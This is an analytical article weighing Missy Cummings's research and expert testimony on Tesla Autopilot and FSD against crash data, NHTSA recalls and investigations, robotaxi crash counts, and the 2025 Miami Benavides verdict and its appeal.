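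A peer-reviewed version, *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Alerting*, appeared in a journal of the IEEE, an engineers' association, online in 2021 and in an issue dated August 2022. It covers the highway, simulated roadworks and lane-drift tests but omits the curve test, the only one in which every car ended safely. The laboratory published work on takeover alerts after the loss of lane markings in a separate paper, which Cummings and colleagues cite, so the omission may be less selective than it looks.

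The conclusions also changed. In 2020 the researchers thought variable computer vision probably caused "some, but not all" of the late alerts, and in the journal version they wrote "many". In both versions they noted that the cars sometimes did best in the hardest conditions. Their example in 2020 was the sharp curves, and they listed obstacles in the road among the easier tasks that the cars handled worse. In the journal version their example of good performance was the construction zone, even though Car 2 failed there every time.

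The journal version goes further on regulation. It criticises NHTSA's practice of waiting for defects to emerge after a product is on sale, and suggests that carmakers might have to pass tests on many cars and several software versions before release. A sample of three cars is enough to show why testing only one can mislead, but not that certification before sale would save lives.

Tesla's supporters objected to the paper when it came out. CleanTechnica's *A Funny Thing About That IEEE Report On Tesla's Autopilot System* brought up Cummings's seat on Veoneer's board and complained that the paper did not specify which crashes it meant by a "recent series of fatal Tesla crashes." The second complaint is fair, since a safety paper should identify the deaths it cites. The article also pointed out that delaying a driver-assistance system may lead to more deaths. That is true if the system prevents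 more deaths than it causes, but neither the article nor the Duke tests can show whether it does.

Dan D. made the better criticism in *Missy Cummings investigates Tesla (Aug 2022 IEEE)*, on an owners' forum. He wrote that the three cars were "slightly different" and that the tests "hardly investigate very much". He also quoted the paper's reason for choosing Tesla, that no other available car could attempt all the scenarios. This reasonably answers the suspicion that Cummings had singled the company out, though it means the paper doesn't compare Tesla with a rival.

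### The robotaxi post of March 2020

Cummings publicly stated a conclusion from her laboratory's experiments on March 26, 2020, months before the report came out in October. In a Twitter post mocking the idea of a Tesla robotaxi service that year, she wrote that the experiments let her say "with certainty" that the company was "not even close to being ready", according to Bloomberg. She was responding to Musk's April 2019 promise that robotaxis should start to appear on the road in 2020 if regulators approved, as Fortune (2019) reported.

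The tests support Cummings better on driverless taxis than on most things. A company that wants to run taxis without drivers needs every car to work, so a single Model 3 that keeps hitting rumble strips is a real objection, however rare the fault is in the fleet. But she tested Autopilot in customers' cars, and Tesla could have been developing a better system. None of the four tests included a junction, a pedestrian or a passenger to pick up. When she said "with certainty", she therefore claimed more than her experiments could support.

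Tesla began piloting the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, five years after her post. Fortune (2025) reported that by July investors most wanted to know how it was performing and how soon it could expand. The first cars carried safety monitors in the front seat, but Tesla began withdrawing them on January 22, 2026. By October the fleet had grown to an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a petition. The document lists no crashes, but the petitioner alleges that the robotaxis speed in active school zones and supplied three links to videos.

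Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data since July 2025, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but its counts come from the public reports.

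The comparison with humans in its headline is harder to accept, because the reports include bumps that an ordinary driver might never report. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, was in eight crashes within two months of its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during faster runs with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The injury categories also need care. In a Dallas case described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, Tesla reported a minor injury with hospitalisation after the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

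In five of the crashes that Motorhead counted, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Cummings was right that Tesla would not carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in 2020. It now does, but its cars still sometimes need a human driver when the software cannot proceed.

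## Crashes, recalls and the Miami trial

While at NHTSA, Cummings wrote a two-page analysis of nearly 400 crashes in which drivers of several makes of car had been using driver-assistance systems. She found that people killed or injured while using the systems were more likely to have been speeding, and she attributed this to drivers trusting the systems too much. "They are letting the cars speed," she said in February 2023, according to Fortune's *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology*.

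The numbers behind the comparison were probably small. She probably used the 392 such crashes that NHTSA counted between July 2021 and May 2022, of which 273 (70%) involved Teslas. The 392 crashes included only six deaths and five serious injuries. According to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), 28% of fatal crashes in the United States in 2024 were speeding-related. If three of the six deaths had involved speeding, the share would have been 50%, but even if the true rate were 28%, three or more would occur by chance about one time in five.

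The definition of speeding also affects the comparison. NHTSA's national figure depends on a police officer noting speed as a factor or charging a driver with an offence, while carmakers' crash reports can include the speed the car recorded. A car's log will show that it was doing 74 mph in a 70 mph zone, which an officer at the scene may be unable to know. Comparing the two sources will therefore tend to show more speeding among users of driver assistance, even if everybody drives alike.

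### Highways and other roads

Road type alone could also produce the pattern. Suppose speeding plays a part in half of serious crashes on highways and a fifth of those elsewhere, whether or not a system is on. If people mostly use the system on highways, speeding will play a part in a larger share of serious crashes with the system on than with it off.

| | Serious crashes with the system on | Of these, speeding | Serious crashes in ordinary driving | Of these, speeding |
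|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 90 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Other roads | 10 | 2 | 70 | 14 |
| All roads | 100 | 47 | 100 | 29 |

The system's users seem much more prone to speeding (47% against 29%), but on each kind of road they speed exactly as often as other drivers. The real shares may be different, so the example doesn't refute Cummings, but she would have to compare crashes on similar roads before blaming overtrust. Even then, a driver who sets the cruise control at 80 may be in a hurry rather than trusting the system too much.

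Tesla's claim that its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on has the same weakness, this time in the company's favour. Suppose cars crash once per 2 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere, again with or without the system. Over 20 million miles, drivers who use the system for 18 million highway miles and 2 million others will have 13 crashes. Drivers without it who cover 6 million highway miles and 14 million others will have 31. The system would appear to make driving more than twice as safe, but only because the drivers using it covered more of their miles on highways.

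Tesla's figures had other problems, according to Mendel Singer, a statistician who testified against the company in Miami in 2025. He said Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or seat-belt pretensioner had fired, but took other cars' crashes from police reports, which include many milder ones. For four years, it had also published wrong figures for driving without Autopilot. His testimony appears in transcript excerpts that someone sent to CleanTechnica for its *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), and the selection favours the plaintiffs.

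Tesla also has a fair complaint about Cummings's source, NHTSA's crash database. The NTSB found in March 2026 that carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes and in how many they report, so the database probably misses some. A company whose cars send it detailed crash data will look worse than one that seldom learns of its crashes.

### The restrictions Cummings proposes

Cummings wants driver-assistance systems not to operate above the speed limit, to require hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and to work only on suitable roads. "The technology is being abused by humans," she said in the 2023 interview, and called for regulations to address the abuse.

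Two fatal crashes in Fords offer a partial test of these ideas. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary cars on interstate highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, killing three people. Ford already restricted BlueCruise to highways and tracked the driver's gaze. But a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and the monitoring could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Restricting where the system works and tracking the driver's gaze are therefore not enough if the monitoring is easy to satisfy.

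The case for a speed cap is stronger in the Philadelphia crash, where the Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision warning and automatic brakes would have been more likely to help at 45 mph, though the driver was also drunk. In San Antonio the car was less than 5 mph over the limit, so a cap would have made little difference. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds, and asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring. Although the NTSB was investigating crashes involving Ford rather than Tesla, its recommendations are much the same as Cummings's.

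A speed cap has practical drawbacks. The car needs accurate data on speed limits, including temporary ones, and a car that keeps to the limit among much faster traffic may itself create a hazard. A driver can also override the cap by pressing the accelerator, unless doing so switches the system off. The European Union has shown that some intervention is feasible. Since 2022 it has required new types of car to have intelligent speed assistance, which responds when a driver exceeds the limit, while the United States has no such rule, according to the IIHS.

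Cummings has admitted that her restrictions would be hard to impose. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA is slow to write rules even when Congress orders it to. For example, NHTSA missed the legal deadline for requiring technology that detects drunk drivers. Carmakers could also repeat Tesla's reply to the NTSB, that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the system.

### The recalls of 2023

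Fortune published its account of Cummings's speeding claim in the same week that Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD. Her interview appeared the day before the recall, which was on February 16, 2023, so she was not commenting on it. NHTSA said the software "may cause crashes" because of how it behaved around intersections and because it sometimes disregarded speed limits. It also might not respond adequately when a driver set a speed above the limit. Tesla corrected the software over the air, and Musk called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The recall mostly concerned cars that drive badly even when their drivers are attentive, which is a different danger from overtrust.

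The December 2023 recall of about two million cars with Autopilot comes much closer to her argument. It followed NHTSA's investigation EA22002, which grew out of the inquiry into crashes with emergency vehicles. NHTSA (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

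Those 111 crashes are the dispute's best evidence for mode confusion, because the driver's own input had turned off Autosteer and the car then ran off the road. The classification doesn't establish that each driver still thought Autosteer was on, since some may have noticed too late. The 211 frontal crashes are consistent with either complacency or ordinary distraction.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot took over much of the driving but did too little to keep the driver involved, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. These findings strongly support Cummings's account of how Autopilot fails, but they do not show how often it fails, because the investigators counted crashes and not the miles driven without one. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis,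 although it conceded in its recall filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

Teslarati reported that the new software added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and that it suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla still did not geofence the system. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

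### What regulators were still investigating in 2026

When NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024, it opened a "recall query" to find out whether the update had worked. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024). The agency knew of at least 20 crashes in updated cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software.

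The camera test is the more worrying result, though it doesn't show how well the update works when the camera can see. Twenty crashes among two million cars mean little without the crash rate before the update. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed the query.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit another vehicle. The agency is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to react. CBT News listed the investigation as active in spring 2026, and Osmonbekov still described it as continuing in late November. Unsafe behaviour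 at intersections was also a reason for the February 2023 recall, so Tesla had either not fully fixed the problem or introduced a similar one since.

NHTSA is separately investigating FSD's performance in fog, glare and other conditions that impair its cameras. In March, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who waited for an alert before paying attention would have had almost no time to act, the danger Cummings warns about.

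### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes, no central divider and a T-intersection at its end.

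According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped the phone and reached down for it.

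The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot for ignoring its warnings. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on. He had done so once on that trip and was one chime away from another strikeout when he crashed.

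The driver's testimony only partly supports the claim that he trusted Autopilot too much. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it would not stop for signs or lights, but he believed that it would stop for a parked car.

### Cummings's evidence

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and hired Cummings as an expert witness. She had testified against the company in at least two other Autopilot cases. Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude her opinions as speculative, though it did not dispute her qualifications. Bloom admitted all of them, allowing Cummings to testify that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, that a steering-wheel sensor was a poor way to monitor attention, that the car should have warned McGee or braked, and that Tesla had warned and trained its customers inadequately. But Bloom barred Cummings from repeating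 certain deposition remarks that the judge found inflammatory and unduly prejudicial.

At her deposition, Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. Bloom let her testify from experience, a ruling that allowed the jury to hear her opinion but did not endorse it. Bloom also noted a survey in Germany, commissioned by Tesla, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That 7% would be many drivers in a fleet of two million, though the survey covered only one name.

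Cummings told the jury in July 2025 that drivers had difficulty accessing the owner's manual, which contained critical warnings, and that Tesla knew before the crash that people were ignoring the alerts in the car. She based the second claim on the deposition of Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak. She also said she had seen no evidence for Tesla's statement to NHTSA that Autopilot had the industry's most robust warnings against misuse. Hightower (2025), in *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial*, reported that she also accused the company of promoting "the abuse and misuse" of the system through its messaging.

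The plaintiffs' lawyer asked why Tesla had not geofenced Autopilot when other carmakers did. "I believe they were using that as a way to sell more cars," Cummings replied, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. She had good evidence that Tesla could have geofenced it, since the company's own expert had admitted this. Her evidence about other carmakers was weaker. She cited General Motors and Ford, but Ford launched BlueCruise only in 2021, and Tesla said that GM was the only carmaker with such a limit in 2019. She was guessing about Tesla's motive, since an engineer can judge whether a safeguard was feasible but has no special insight into why executives left it out.

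Cummings was also partly guessing about what McGee was thinking. She told jurors that he had reached for the phone because his "copilot" was driving. McGee had described the car as a copilot, but he never testified that this was why he reached down. Tesla's lawyers cross-examined her at the trial. Under their questioning at an earlier deposition, she had agreed that it would be "speculative" to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot, and that he might have been distracted anyway.

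### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that McGee was wholly to blame because he was pressing the accelerator and overriding the cruise control, and that no technology on the market in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Nobody disputed that he had raised the speed to 62 mph, but the two sides disagreed about what pressing the pedal switched off. Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree, and the plaintiffs said the car should still have warned him or braked.

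Tesla had a good argument on emergency braking. Its representative said the automatic brakes of 2019 would not have acted at a T-intersection like this one, and Tesla argued that the plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, could not name another car that would have done what he faulted Autopilot for not doing. Cummings replied that Tesla had not told owners about this limitation.

The argument is weaker for the other safeguards. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road, though McGee might then have crashed while steering for himself. It could also have locked him out for longer than it took to shift into park and back. Cummings said at her deposition that the December 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would "probably" have been suspended from Autopilot that day. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, so her inference is reasonable, and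 suspending him required no technology that Tesla lacked in 2019.

The sensor detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so it treated him as complying even though he was looking at the floor. This supports Cummings's criticism of relying on the sensor, since a camera that watched his eyes might have detected his inattention. But it also counts against her proposal to require hands on the wheel, which would not have caught him.

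### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that after the verdict, Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car although the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day.

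The verdict supports Cummings's central contention that a carmaker can share the blame when a driver stops supervising. The jury considered two claims, defective design and failure to warn, and the design claim covered both the lack of road limits and the weak driver monitoring. A general finding of fault does not show which of these persuaded the jurors. It also does not settle whether the name misled McGee, and Bloom had already dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim, according to a later order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The punitive award shows that the jurors thought Tesla deserved punishment, but not that they accepted Cummings's view of its motive. They did not have to decide whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, and they could not have determined that from one crash in 2019.

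In October 2025, Bloom imposed sanctions on Tesla for violations that she considered "willful" and "deliberate". The company had assured the plaintiffs that there were no such data from the crash, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve them. In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found that the evidence amply supported the jury's verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

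Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argue that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. If the court agrees, it could reject the legal basis for Cummings's point about geofencing without disputing her engineering argument. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to warrant punitive damages.

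The attorneys general of the circuit's three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would cut the total to about $170 million and leave the finding of fault in place. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.
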